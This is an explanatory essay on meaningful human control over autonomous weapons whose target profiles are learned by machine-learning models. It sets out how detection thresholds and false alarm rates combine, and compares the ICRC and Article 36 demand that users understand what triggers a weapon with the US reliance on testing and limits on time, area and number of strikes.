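# Meaningful human control over learned target recognition in autonomous weapon systems

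## What a learned target profile is and what meaningful human control asks for

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone activates it, identifies, selects and engages (applies force to) targets without further human intervention. Nobody checks the particular vehicle or missile before the weapon strikes it. The weapon compares its sensor signals with a stored description of a target, called a target profile, and strikes what matches. For decades engineers wrote these profiles as rules. With machine learning, a model can instead derive the profile from examples, as a large set of numbers that no person wrote or can simply read. Meaningful human control is the demand that people keep enough understanding of, and influence over, a weapon's use of force to make the decision theirs. That demand is much easier to define for a rule than for a set of numbers.

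Most parties to the debate, including the US Department of Defense, share some version of this definition. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the "standard view" and point out that it covers purely mechanical devices and sophisticated AI, transparent systems and opaque ones, and even landmines. Narrower definitions also have problems. The British defence ministry used to reserve the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand higher-level intent, and could therefore report that it had no such weapons. In September 2026 the UN's expert group on the subject, which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), settled on wording based on what a system can do. According to a UN transcript, its chair explained that a weapon still meets the definition when people name a class of targets and the system picks the objects within it.

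The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose mandate includes promoting the law of armed conflict, also takes the broad view. The definition in its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) covers autonomous weapons whether or not they use AI. It excludes missiles that lock on to a target someone has already chosen. It also excludes software that recommends targets to an analyst, because at least one human decision always comes between such software and a strike, as the international lawyer Aurel Sari notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

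Richard Moyes distinguishes autonomous weapons from older arms in a 2019 discussion paper for Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons policy. An artillery crew applies force to a "where and when", because someone has judged that the target is at that place at that time, whereas an autonomous weapon applies force to a "what". The user knows the kind of thing the weapon will strike and the area and period in which it will search, but not which object will trigger it, or exactly where or when.

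One such weapon, the Phalanx, is a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles. It entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. According to the ICRC, militaries typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always supervised by an operator who can intervene. These restrictions have kept the problem of the profile fairly small. Both the ICRC and Sari expect the restrictions to loosen, and Sari gives machine learning as one reason, since it lets a weapon recognise a wider range of targets in busier surroundings.

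### Profiles that people wrote

A pressure mine has about the simplest profile there is. In Moyes's illustration for Article 36, an anti-personnel mine explodes under anything that presses on it with more than 10 kilograms, and an anti-vehicle mine under anything over 150, though the thresholds of real mines vary. The anti-personnel mine was designed for enemy soldiers, but a child, a goat or a tractor fits its profile equally well.

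Air defence uses tighter rules. In the podcast *Target profiles and labels* (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021), Richard Moyes says the profile might combine a radar signature with a certain speed and direction of travel. Few things in the sky are that fast and heading straight for the defended ship. But Elizabeth Minor recalls in the same discussion that missile defence systems have fired on civilian aircraft that also fell within the profile.

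Every profile covers both the things its designers meant to hit and other things that happen to match, and the share of unintended matches varies widely. A torpedo that detects the acoustic signature of one particular enemy ship will encounter very little else that matches, while a weapon that detects the heat of vehicle engines will match any truck on the road. Designers can narrow a profile, but the weapon will then fail to recognize real targets whose signals differ slightly from it. Alternatively, they can leave the profile broad and rely on the user to keep other things out of the area.

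People can reason from a written rule, even a very crude one. A commander who knows that the mine is triggered by "anything over 150 kilograms" can work out, without running a test, that a loaded farm cart will probably set it off and that a person on foot will not. The rule is a poor description of a tank, but anyone can see how it is poor. If somebody lowers the threshold from 150 to 120, the change is visible in the text of the rule.

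### From labelled images to a strike

A learned target profile comes from a model trained on examples rather than from rules that people wrote. People first decide which types of target the weapon should recognise. They collect images, or radar or infrared recordings, of those targets and of many other things, and label each one, for example as "tank", "truck", "bus" or "nothing of interest". A training procedure then runs the examples through a model in batches. The model's outputs are more or less random at first, but after each batch the procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its outputs closer to the labels. After a very large number of adjustments, the engineers stop training and freeze the numbers.

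In use, the model gives each new picture from the sensor a score for each target type, which measures how strongly the picture resembles what the model has learned to associate with that label. If the score for "tank" passes a set level, called the confidence threshold, the system treats the object as a tank. The weapon then engages if the other conditions are also met, such as the object being inside the permitted area during the permitted hours. Together, the frozen numbers and the threshold define what counts as a target, as "150 kilograms" does in the mine.

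People still make choices throughout this process, and some of these choices are about who may die, though they rarely look like it at the time.

Developing a learned target profile involves choices about data, labels, target types and the threshold. Somebody decides which countries, seasons, camera angles and makes of vehicle the data covers, and which harmless objects it includes, since the model can only learn to tell tanks from the things it has seen beside them. Annotators must decide whether a burnt-out tank or one on a transporter counts as a tank, and how to label a self-propelled howitzer, which has tracks, a turret and a long gun but is not a tank. Somebody also chooses the list of target types, and a single type called "armoured vehicle" leads to different mistakes from five separate ones. Finally, someone sets the threshold. Most of these people work long before any attack and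 far away from it. Minor and colleagues explain that designers fix the profile during development, and that it becomes fundamental again in use, when the system constantly compares it with the world outside.

None of these people directly chooses the pattern that the model ends up responding to. Training favours anything in the pictures that helps to separate one label from another. Suppose that most of the tanks in a collection stood on churned-up ground, and most of the trucks on asphalt. Mud then helps to tell them apart, and a model that relies on it will score well on further pictures taken in the same places. The label is still "tank", but the pattern is something like "long, low, angular object with mud around it". Even that description is too simple, because the real pattern is a combination of many small image features for which there may be no words.

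Minor and colleagues describe two translations. Designers translate a human concept into a pattern of data, and the machine then compares real-world data with that pattern. Either step can go wrong. A mine has this problem too, since ten kilograms is a terrible translation of "soldier", but its mistake is easy to see. With a learned profile, Moyes warned in the 2019 paper for Article 36, people may be unable to work out which features trigger recognition, and the objects the system wrongly matches may not resemble the target in any way a human would notice. If that is right, users can't predict the system's mistakes from common sense, as people have always done with crude weapons. They have to find the mistakes by testing the system, and they can only test what they think of. How much newer ways of inspecting models have changed this since 2019 is an empirical question.

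The gap also affects the weapon's operator. Sari reports a widespread working assumption that autonomous weapons do not define their own target sets. On this assumption, an operator tells the system to find enemy vehicles of a certain kind, and the system finds them. The operator can know what a written profile contains, but with a learned profile the operator only chooses a word from a list, and the weapon acts on the pattern the model learned for that word. If the developers retrain the model on new data, that pattern can change while the word stays the same.

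### The threshold and two kinds of error

A recognition system can miss a real target or mistake something else for one. The detection rate is the share of real targets that it recognises, and the false alarm rate is the share of other objects that it treats as targets. Changing the threshold to raise the detection rate also raises the false alarm rate. The following table illustrates this with invented figures for a test on 100 tanks and 1,000 other vehicles.

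| Confidence threshold | Tanks recognised, of 100 (detection rate) | Other vehicles treated as tanks, of 1,000 (false alarm rate) | Share of all matches that are tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98 (98%) | 200 (20%) | 33% |
| 0.5 | 92 (92%) | 80 (8%) | 53% |
| 0.7 | 80 (80%) | 20 (2%) | 80% |
| 0.9 | 55 (55%) | 5 (0.5%) | 92% |

No single row is correct. A ship's crew with a missile twenty seconds away will want something near the top, because failing to detect it may sink the ship and little else in the air usually moves like a missile. For a weapon that searches a road with buses on it, even the bottom row might be too permissive. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many wrong strikes to accept for each target that would otherwise get away. That is a judgement about the attack, but an engineer may have made it a year earlier when filling in a settings file.

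The last column is the one that people tend to get wrong. A false alarm rate of 2% sounds as though 2% of strikes would go astray. In the invented test, at a threshold of 0.7, it is already 20%, since there are ten times as many other vehicles as tanks. Now send the same system, with the same threshold, to a place with 10 tanks and 1,000 other vehicles. It will match 8 tanks and 20 other vehicles, so that five out of seven matches are wrong, and nothing about the model has changed. Moyes makes the general point for Article 36: the chance that such a weapon hits a military vehicle may depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are around. (It also follows that a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance that the object is a tank, tempting as that reading is.)

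A commander therefore cannot forecast strikes from the error rates alone. The commander also needs an estimate of what is in the area, and the area must resemble the test conditions. Engineers call a difference between the test conditions and the area "distribution shift".

### The people and the rules

Here, the operator is the person who activates and supervises the weapon, and the commander is the person who authorizes its use in a given attack. In a small unit they may be the same person.

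Both act under international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Its rule of distinction permits attacks only on combatants and military objectives, not on civilians or civilian objects. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take constant care to spare civilians and to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.

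These duties fall on people, but lawyers disagree about when people must carry them out. The ICRC holds that each strike by an autonomous weapon is an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. The commander must therefore judge at that moment whether every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it, over the whole area and period of operation. The ICRC adds that nobody can do this unless strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small. Sari argues instead that the duty to verify applies to the actual person or object the weapon is about to hit, and that the commander has only a category of target at activation. On this view, the duty must continue after activation, and some of its elements fall to the machine.

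The content of the profile matters legally whether the ICRC or Sari is right. On the ICRC's reading, commanders have to foresee everything that might match the profile. On Sari's, the match is part of the verification, so if the model responds to mud, a match confirms only that mud is present.

### Where the demand for meaningful human control came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" goes back to Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a short paper on British policy. That March, a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, had told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But two years earlier, the Ministry of Defence had written in a doctrine note that it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and that this would be legal if the controlling system could be shown to have assessed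 the legal principles properly. Article 36 saw that the government could take this step and still claim to keep its promise of human control, because someone always sets some parameters for the mission. It therefore argued that the control had to be *meaningful* and extend to each individual attack.

Article 36 listed three minimum requirements. The first was information: the operator and the planners needed to know about the target area, the aims of the mission, the effects of the weapon, and why any specific object had been suggested as a target. The second was a positive human action to start the attack, and the third was that the people who assessed the information and carried out the attack should answer for the outcome. The demand to know *why* an object had been suggested was not unusual in 2013. For the ship-mounted guns and armour-seeking munitions then in service, the paper observed,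 the case for lawful use rested on the operator's understanding of how the sensor worked and control over where and for how long it operated. A learned profile weakens that understanding but leaves the control over place and duration intact, and much of the later argument is about whether that control is enough on its own.

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that people were repeating the phrase "meaningful human control" without the words "over individual attacks". As a result, some meant control over the weapon system, others meant control over its critical functions, and others meant what Article 36 had originally meant. Article 36 (2015) restated to British members of parliament that, at a minimum, control had to amount to more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompted them to.

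A year later the political scientist Heather Roff and Moyes wrote a briefing for the diplomats in Geneva, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, which derived the idea of meaningful human control from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

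The first premise is less contentious but also less useful, since hardly anyone proposes a weapon that no person activates. The second makes control depend on the state of someone's mind, which has an awkward consequence for learned profiles that the two authors did not spell out. They had in mind a person who approves strikes one at a time. But a commander who authorises a weapon to hunt for "tanks" over forty square kilometres, and who knows nothing about the learned pattern that the word stands for, seems to be in much the same position as the button-presser, except that the commander decides earlier and more strikes follow.

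Roff and Moyes deliberately left open how much clarity would be enough. They used "meaningful" to mark work that states still had to do, and listed elements that increase control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the context; timely human action with a chance to intervene; and accountability. They said that the sufficient level of each would be hard to specify and that the choice would be political.

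"It goes off under anything heavier than 150 kilograms" describes a mine's target profile well enough for the designer, the lawyer who reviews the weapon, the commander and the operator. No such sentence describes a learned profile. The engineers may know the training data, the testers the error rates, and the commander the road and who drives on it, but perhaps nobody knows the pattern the system has learned. People who all say they want meaningful human control disagree about who must understand what, and how well.

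## The view that users must understand what will trigger the weapon

The most demanding view is that people who use an autonomous weapon must understand what will trigger it, and that nobody may use a weapon that makes this impossible. Article 36, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch hold this view, as does Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of 270 organisations that Human Rights Watch co-founded. The campaign's guide for policy makers, *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021), calls for a ban on systems whose triggering conditions "cannot be predicted or understood". All four would still permit some autonomous weapons under strict rules, and Human Rights Watch (2025) accepted in the UN talks that human control need not be absolute.

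### From legal judgement to understanding

The argument runs as follows:

1. Under IHL, people must judge whether a particular attack is lawful.
2. To judge an attack, they must know what could trigger the weapon's force, and roughly where and when.
3. If nobody can describe a weapon's target profile, they do not know what could trigger it.
4. They therefore cannot make the judgement, so they may not use the weapon.

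In its position paper of December 2025, the ICRC explains that people must make the legal judgments because states and armed groups are abstract entities, so the law can only work through what human beings decide and do. Some of its rules expressly address "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A machine may carry out technical tasks, such as measuring a radar signature, but a person must determine whether the object is a military objective and whether the machine's processing is good enough for the particular attack to be lawful. In *Targeting people*, a policy note for Article 36, Brehm (2019) adds that attackers must be able to assess the expected civilian harm and call off the attack if that harm would be disproportionate.

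The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know the exact place or object it will strike, so they must judge its likely effects mainly from the target profile. If the weapon homes in on engine heat, a commander who doesn't know that civilian lorries match the profile cannot estimate the civilian harm. Moyes wrote for Article 36 that it would be "wholly unsatisfactory" for a commander to excuse the destruction of civilian vehicles by saying they hadn't known this. The ICRC goes further and considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon without knowing whether anything besides enemy military vehicles could trigger it, and what. The attack would then be unlawful even if the weapon hit only tanks.

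The ICRC applies the phrase "blind firing" to the use of a weapon whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain. A blindfolded soldier cannot aim even an excellent rifle at anything in particular.

Lawyers dispute parts of this view. IHL requires attackers to direct each attack at a "specific military objective", and SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, reports disagreement about whether that can mean a class of targets or must mean one specific target. If a class is enough, the commander need not foresee each object the weapon will strike, but must still know that it will strike members of that class and little else. Sari objects that nobody can finish verifying a target when the weapon is activated, but the commander would still need similar knowledge. According to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*, people's tasks before launch include choosing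 the criteria for a category of targets, constructing the profile and setting the level of confidence that a match must reach. With a learned profile, people may complete these tasks without knowing what will match the profile.

The campaigners also have reasons that don't depend on IHL. *Machines should not decide on life and death* (2025), from the Dutch peace organisation PAX, reproduces a Stop Killer Robots statement that PAX's Roos Boer delivered to the expert group in September 2025. The statement rejects the idea that rules on human control serve only to secure compliance with existing law, and describes such control as a way of drawing "red lines to protect our humanity". Someone who holds this position would still hold it even if they learned that a machine breaks the law less often than soldiers do.

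### Article 36's rules for target profiles

In a 2019 paper for Article 36, Moyes turned the demand for understanding into a set of possible rules. Diplomats had by then spent five years disagreeing about which machines were intelligent enough to count as autonomous. Moyes proposed to set that question aside and regulate the process that all these weapons share, in which sensors collect data, a machine analyses it, and the weapon applies force if the result matches the target profile. The profile is part of how the weapon works, and it also lets an operator form expectations about the weapon.

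There was some precedent for this in negotiations on landmines, where states had argued about sensitive fuses and anti-handling devices because either could let a person set off a mine meant for vehicles.

The table lists the rules Moyes suggested for the profile itself, with their consequences for a learned one.

| Subject | Proposed rule | Consequence for a learned target profile |
|---|---|---|
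| People | Ban profiles that represent people in any form. A weaker alternative would allow them only where forces have effectively excluded civilians. | Developers could not train a weapon to recognise "soldier". |
| Identity | Ban profiles that sort targets by age, race, gender or other social identity, including profiles that might do so inadvertently. | Developers would have to look for patterns that nobody intended. |
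| Mixed matches | Where civilian and military objects both match, ban use in places where they mingle, or require forces to keep civilians out. | Users would need to know the likely false alarms before choosing an area. |
| Change | Ban profiles that change, or first take shape, during use. | In-use learning would be illegal. |
| Understanding | Oblige users to understand the profile, including the things that match it but are not military objectives. | Someone would have to find those things and tell the users. |
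| Reliance | Forbid users to assume, in their legal judgements, that the weapon will itself recognise and avoid civilians. | A good test score on recognising ambulances could not justify a riskier attack. |

Moyes added duties to understand how much force each strike applies and to control the area and duration of use, the number of strikes in an attack, and the delay between the commander's judgement and the weapon's operation.

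Without the ban on changes during use, a state could argue that a weapon which rewrites its own profile has not really changed, because its legal reviewers approved the capacity to do so in advance. Moyes thought this would defeat the purpose of legal review, since what the weapon treats as a target is critical to any legal understanding of it. Moyes accepted changes between uses if the new profile was approved for that weapon and the commander understood it. With a retrained model, the commander's understanding is harder to achieve than approval, because the name of the target type on the operator's screen stays the same.

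The rule against relying on the weapon to avoid civilians addresses a common proposal for weapons that hold their fire when they detect an ambulance. The law presumes that things are civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary. A weapon with a list of protected objects tends to reverse this presumption, because people have to look like something on the list to be safe. Such a list could also miss some of the many kinds of vehicle that serve as ambulances in war. The commander would also have to understand two profiles, one for what the weapon strikes and one for what it spares. Moyes found a simple version tolerable, such as a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire. But image recognition makes it hard to keep the two kinds of profile separate. A model trained to tell tanks from buses has also learned something about buses, so its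 users will be tempted to rely on it to spare them.

Moyes doubted that states could reach the same result under existing law. Each state reviews its own weapons, and only against existing legal obligations, none of which explicitly mentions a weapon that develops its own target profile.

### The ICRC's proposed prohibitions and restrictions

The ICRC calls for a treaty that would prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon. The first is unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose functioning and effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The second is weapons designed or used to target humans directly.

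A weapon can fall under the ban on unpredictability because of its design or the circumstances of its use. If nobody could foresee its effects even in the conditions its makers expect, the ICRC regards it as indiscriminate by nature, and existing law forbids it. If the weapon is not indiscriminate by nature but the commander cannot foresee what it will do in a particular setting, such as a valley at night, using it there is an indiscriminate attack. In both cases the ICRC wants the user to know what the sensors measure, how the profile defines a target, and what could go wrong, including malfunction, tampering and enemy deception.

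The ICRC's position paper leaves unclear how much machine learning its ban would cover. The executive summary gives the example of machine learning that lets a weapon's functioning "change after being activated". A model that engineers freeze before release would not fit that description. However, the list of proposed rules at the end includes weapons that incorporate machine learning among those "likely to exhibit such unpredictable effects", without requiring that their functioning change after activation. The ICRC's tests are also matters of degree, because users must be able to predict effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty". A frozen model with a long, honestly reported test record might pass or fail, depending on who decides what is reasonable.

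A later advocacy paper by the ICRC (2026) warns that AI, "particularly non-deterministic AI", makes weapons exponentially less predictable. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) cautions that realistic simulations can only indicate how simpler, deterministic systems will behave. These warnings fit weapons that learn in use, or swarms whose members react to one another. They apply less well to a frozen image classifier, which is normally deterministic in that the same picture gets the same score every time. It is hard to predict because nobody can list in advance all the pictures it will be given, or state the rule by which it will score them. Boer's statement recognises this, objecting that limits on "real-time machine learning" alone would not prevent a loss of understanding.

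The same gap affects a safeguard that Bonnie Docherty defended before the expert group in September 2026. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Docherty urged states to keep a provision under which only a human can change a weapon's target and mission parameters. An engineer who installs a retrained model satisfies that provision, even if nobody knows how the target profile has changed. Docherty also wanted to keep the requirement that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which provides most of the protection when the profile is learned. Human Rights Watch had called those qualities essential to meaningful control in an earlier statement.

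For weapons that neither ban covers, the ICRC proposes a combination of restrictions. Users could direct them only at objects that are military by nature, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. The rules would also limit the area and duration of use and the number of engagements. As far as feasible, a person would supervise the weapon and be able to intervene and switch it off; otherwise, the weapon would need an effective way to destroy or disable itself. The ICRC points out that militaries already follow much of this combination, and thinks a treaty would work best if states agreed on it before they field weapons for other kinds of target.

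### The requisitioned bus

In August 2026 the ICRC asked the expert group to add two provisions to its draft text. The first, set out in the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, or "the target profile of which otherwise represents one or more persons". The second, which earlier drafts had included, would limit the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature".

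Under IHL, an object can be a military objective by its nature, location, purpose or use. Tanks, warships and military radars qualify by nature. A hotel qualifies by use while troops are staying in it, and a bridge by purpose when enemy forces are about to cross it. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to move its soldiers. The bus may be a lawful target while the army is using it, but it is protected again once it returns to purely civilian use. This can happen after a commander activates the weapon and before the weapon strikes.

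A bus looks the same whether or not it is carrying soldiers, so a profile based on its appearance cannot capture the difference. Suppose forty identical buses run along a road and two of them are carrying soldiers. A model that recognises buses perfectly will give all forty a high score, and if the weapon strikes whatever matches the profile, 38 of the 40 possible strikes are wrong. Raising the score required for a match does not help, because it excludes the soldiers' buses along with the rest. More training data does not help either, because the developers would be labelling identical pictures "target" and "not a target". A weapon that had detected the soldiers getting on might do better, but it would also have to detect them getting off. The ICRC doubts that anyone can standardise the cues to an enemy's intentions in a profile at all.

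The "by nature" rule therefore confines autonomous weapons to targets whose appearance is a fairly good guide to their legal status. Few merchant ships have the sonar signature, shape and course of a particular type of military submarine, whereas the utility trucks that soldiers drive look like the ones civilians flee in. Understanding a profile better does not make appearance a more reliable guide. A commander who fully understood a "bus" profile still could not use it to tell military buses from civilian ones.

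The ICRC claims only that the rule lowers the risk. The rule applies to the kind of target people choose and cannot guarantee what a model has learned. A profile for "tank" would formally comply with the rule even if the model responded to churned-up mud. The legal status of a real tank can also change, because IHL requires that destroying it offer a definite military advantage at the time, and destroying a wreck by the roadside may offer none.

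A person's status can change within seconds. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to shoulder it. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base remains protected if the motive is private profit, but is a lawful target while the act lasts if the aim is to help the enemy. Moyes, writing for Article 36, also objects on moral grounds that such a weapon reduces people to data points and kills them on that basis, an objection that better recognition would not answer.

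Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2022) would leave weapons with vehicle profiles outside the ban, even when there are people inside the vehicles, because the designers did not build those profiles to target people. The weapons would still be subject to meaningful human control. But if soldiers stand beside most of the trucks in the training data, the model may come to respond partly to the soldiers, even though nobody designed it to, and nobody will know unless they check.

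Holders of this view consider an intelligible target profile necessary, but a profile can be intelligible and still unacceptable. Few weapons have a profile that is easier to state than the anti-personnel mine's, yet states restricted mines in 1980 and added requirements for fencing and monitoring in 1996. Most states then judged these measures insufficient for anti-personnel mines and banned them in 1997.

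### Weapons that soldiers cannot explain

Soldiers use many weapons whose workings they could not explain. Few people who fire a guided missile could describe how its seeker processes a radar echo, and hardly anyone thinks this makes firing it unlawful. If the requirement to understand a weapon meant knowing this kind of technical detail, it would rule out much of a modern arsenal.

The reply is that these soldiers can still state what the weapon responds to. According to the ICRC, the user of a laser-guided bomb has to know that it follows a laser, because smoke can interfere with the laser, and the user of a GPS-guided bomb has to know that false signals can lead it astray. Neither has to know any optics or orbital mechanics. Moyes, writing for Article 36, likewise conceded that a commander need not know the sensor values that lead to a strike, only what they mean in practice. But the people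 who test the weapon must then have looked for unintended matches. If they try a heat-seeking weapon only on armoured vehicles, they cannot tell a commander that it strikes nothing else.

Users can have a correct description of a simple target profile and still misjudge what will trigger the weapon. Most people would assume that a child on foot cannot set off an anti-vehicle mine with a threshold of 150 kilograms. Moyes cites research from 2001 in which sports scientists at Loughborough University found that a skipping child quite easily can, because landing multiplies the force. However, the scientists knew from the description what to measure, and people could use it to think of things that might press that hard, such as a skipping child. A learned profile gives people no such clue about where to look, unless explanation methods can supply one.

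Commanders also rely on human lookouts, and nobody can write down the rule by which a lookout recognises a tank. Supporters of the view can fairly answer that a commander can question a lookout, that the lookout has legal duties too, and that people can roughly foresee each other's mistakes. But if knowing roughly what mistakes to expect is enough for control, the commander does not strictly need a description of the pattern that triggers the weapon, only reliable knowledge of what the system will get wrong.

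Moyes asks states about these two kinds of ignorance separately. He first asks whether they would accept a profile, such as one built with a neural network, when the commander knows what it is meant to target but not the physical characteristics it actually matches. He also asks whether they would accept a profile when the commander does not know what else might match. The argument from legal judgement rules out the second kind of ignorance, but rules out the first only if it leads to the second, as Moyes feared it would with machine learning. Good enough testing could in principle prevent that.

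Whether one attack is lawful is also a separate question from whether the weapon should be banned. According to SIPRI, it is common ground that a user who cannot reasonably predict a weapon's effects will struggle to comply with IHL, but it is disputed whether unpredictability can be a criterion for prohibition. In a stretch of desert that holds only enemy armour, what else would match the target profile matters much less. A commander there might judge the attack lawful while knowing little about the learned pattern, as long as nobody else drives into the area.

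## The view that tested performance and limits on use are enough

A commander who sends a weapon into a desert that holds only enemy armour does not need to know what its model has learned. The outcome is foreseeable because test results show how often the weapon recognises its intended targets, and the limits of the mission keep everything else out of its reach. Supporters of a less demanding view think a commander controls any weapon with good enough test results and tight enough limits on its use, even if no one can describe the pattern that triggers it. US policy comes close to this view, and American bills from 2026 would write parts of it into law.

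### Foreseeing effects without explaining them

The rules of distinction and proportionality concern effects and do not mention a weapon's inner workings. People often learn what something will do by testing it repeatedly. Artillery officers use tables based largely on test firings to find how widely shells scatter at a given range. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain.

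Knowing how a weapon works is no substitute for such a record. A mine's trigger can be fully described as "anything over 150 kilograms", but nobody can tell from that how many farm carts will cross it. In an April 2026 paper addressed to Congress, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) contrasts learned targeting with older systems such as the Patriot air defence system, whose if-then rules engineers can trace. ARI means this as a warning about machine learning, but it concedes that the older systems had tragic accidents too. Engineers could at least explain those accidents afterwards, but a supporter of testing would rather have known the accident rate beforehand.

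Two researchers at a Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security, worked out what control means on such an approach. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from weapons already in service, because they thought any usable definition had to fit those. One of their examples is a fighter pilot with seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot relies entirely on sensors and computers, and a computer then guides the missile, yet they count this as meaningful control. They conclude that control has three components:

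- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful.
- Designers have built and tested the weapon, and operators have had the training, to make control over its use effective.

Article 36 wanted users to know why a system suggested any specific object as a target, but this view requires only that they have enough information to act lawfully. An error rate combined with a good picture of the road might be enough. The last component also makes testing part of control itself, whereas Article 36's requirements all concerned the people who plan and carry out the attack.

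For Horowitz and Scharre, the purpose of human control is to help people use weapons lawfully. They ask what problem would remain if an autonomous weapon could meet every legal requirement. They report that advocates of a stricter standard worry that nobody might be accountable when the weapon malfunctions, that people might lose moral responsibility for killing, and that a single failure could lead the weapon to attack many wrong targets.

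If control is only a means to lawful attacks, it can be the wrong means. The lawyer Shin-Shin Hua argued in 2020 that human control over machine-learning weapons can make compliance with the law worse. One can imagine an exhausted operator who overrides a correct "not a target" classification because the vehicle looks threatening. Finding out how often this happens would require testing operators and models on the same task. Even if it happens often, it only counts against having a person confirm each strike, because somebody still has to decide where and when to use the weapon.

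### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The American standard is human judgment rather than control. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023, requires designs that let both the commander and the operator exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they don't have to control it by hand, and the directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons. A 2018 US government paper describes "appropriate" as a flexible term because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

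The directive is more concrete about testing. A weapon must work as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. It must complete its engagements within a time frame and area that match the commander's intentions, and if it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Senior officials review most such weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this in cases of urgent military need. A system that changes, for instance through machine learning, must be tested again.

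Commanders and operators also need training and doctrine that let them understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of the weapon's autonomy, and the interface must be easy for trained operators to understand. Tests can measure capabilities and limitations. "Functioning" could mean more, but a lesson explaining that the weapon compares images with a trained model and stops at the edge of its area would probably satisfy the requirement. The requirement does not clearly oblige anyone to find out whether the model responds to mud.

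This standard is now under revision. Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, had the task of updating the directive in 2022, according to NOTUS in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until early September, and called for annual reviews after that. In late September Xinhua (2026) relayed a *Washington Post* report that the department was still revising the text and that the government had not published a new version. None appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text is still the public standard.

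The memorandum gives some hint of what the government wants. It calls for military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. None of the four definitions requires anyone to be able to explain an output. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid revision. He asked what would mitigate those risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgment. Shortened testing would do the most damage to the view discussed here, because a commander who relies on test results instead of understanding how the system works has little basis for trusting it if the testing is inadequate.

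### How limits on a mission control force

Suppose a commander wants to stop an armoured column in a river valley, using a weapon that circles overhead and dives on whatever its model classifies as a tank. The commander limits it to tanks, four square kilometres of the valley floor, thirty minutes and three strikes.

The limit on area matters most, because it determines what the model will encounter and therefore which errors it can make. If the villagers left a valley last week and scouts see no other vehicles, a model that confuses lorries with tanks will have no lorries to misidentify. The commander does not need to know about this weakness or its cause, but must rely on scouts, who can be wrong, to establish that the valley is empty.

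The time limit stops the weapon from operating after that knowledge is out of date. A report that the valley is empty may hold true for half an hour, but by evening families may be driving back to fetch their furniture. The limit also leaves less time for a target's legal status to change, as happens with the requisitioned bus when the soldiers get off.

A limit on the number of strikes caps the damage if everything else goes wrong. A weapon limited to three strikes can make at most three wrong ones, whatever its model has learned, and the commander has to look again before authorising more. The limit must cover the whole attack, because weapons that use the same model share its weaknesses. If one of two hundred single-warhead weapons mistakes a milk lorry for a tank, the others may well do so too, which is the kind of mass failure that Horowitz and Scharre mention.

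The limits on time, number of strikes and area don't depend on the model. The weapon applies them with a clock, a strike counter and a map boundary, which follow written rules that an inspector can check, although an enemy who jams satellite navigation may defeat the boundary. However, the weapon can only apply the restriction to tanks through the model. Narrowing the permitted types from "vehicles" to "tanks" has probably made the attack safer, but only tests can show by how much.

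The ICRC proposes similar limits, but in addition to the commander's understanding of the model. On this view, the limits replace some of that understanding, because the commander needs to know less about the model when its use is more tightly limited.

Tested performance and limits on use could also replace live supervision. A weapon that has lost radio contact cannot receive an order to stop. ARI wants people to stay involved in lethal decisions, but it accepts that lost communications are the strongest operational case for taking them out of the immediate loop. A defender of such weapons can argue that the commander exercises control in advance by setting the limits, much like a gunner who cannot call back a shell. This comparison is fair for a short attack, because little on the ground can change before either the shell or the weapon strikes. But if a weapon searches for six hours, everything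 the commander knew at launch may be out of date by the time it attacks.

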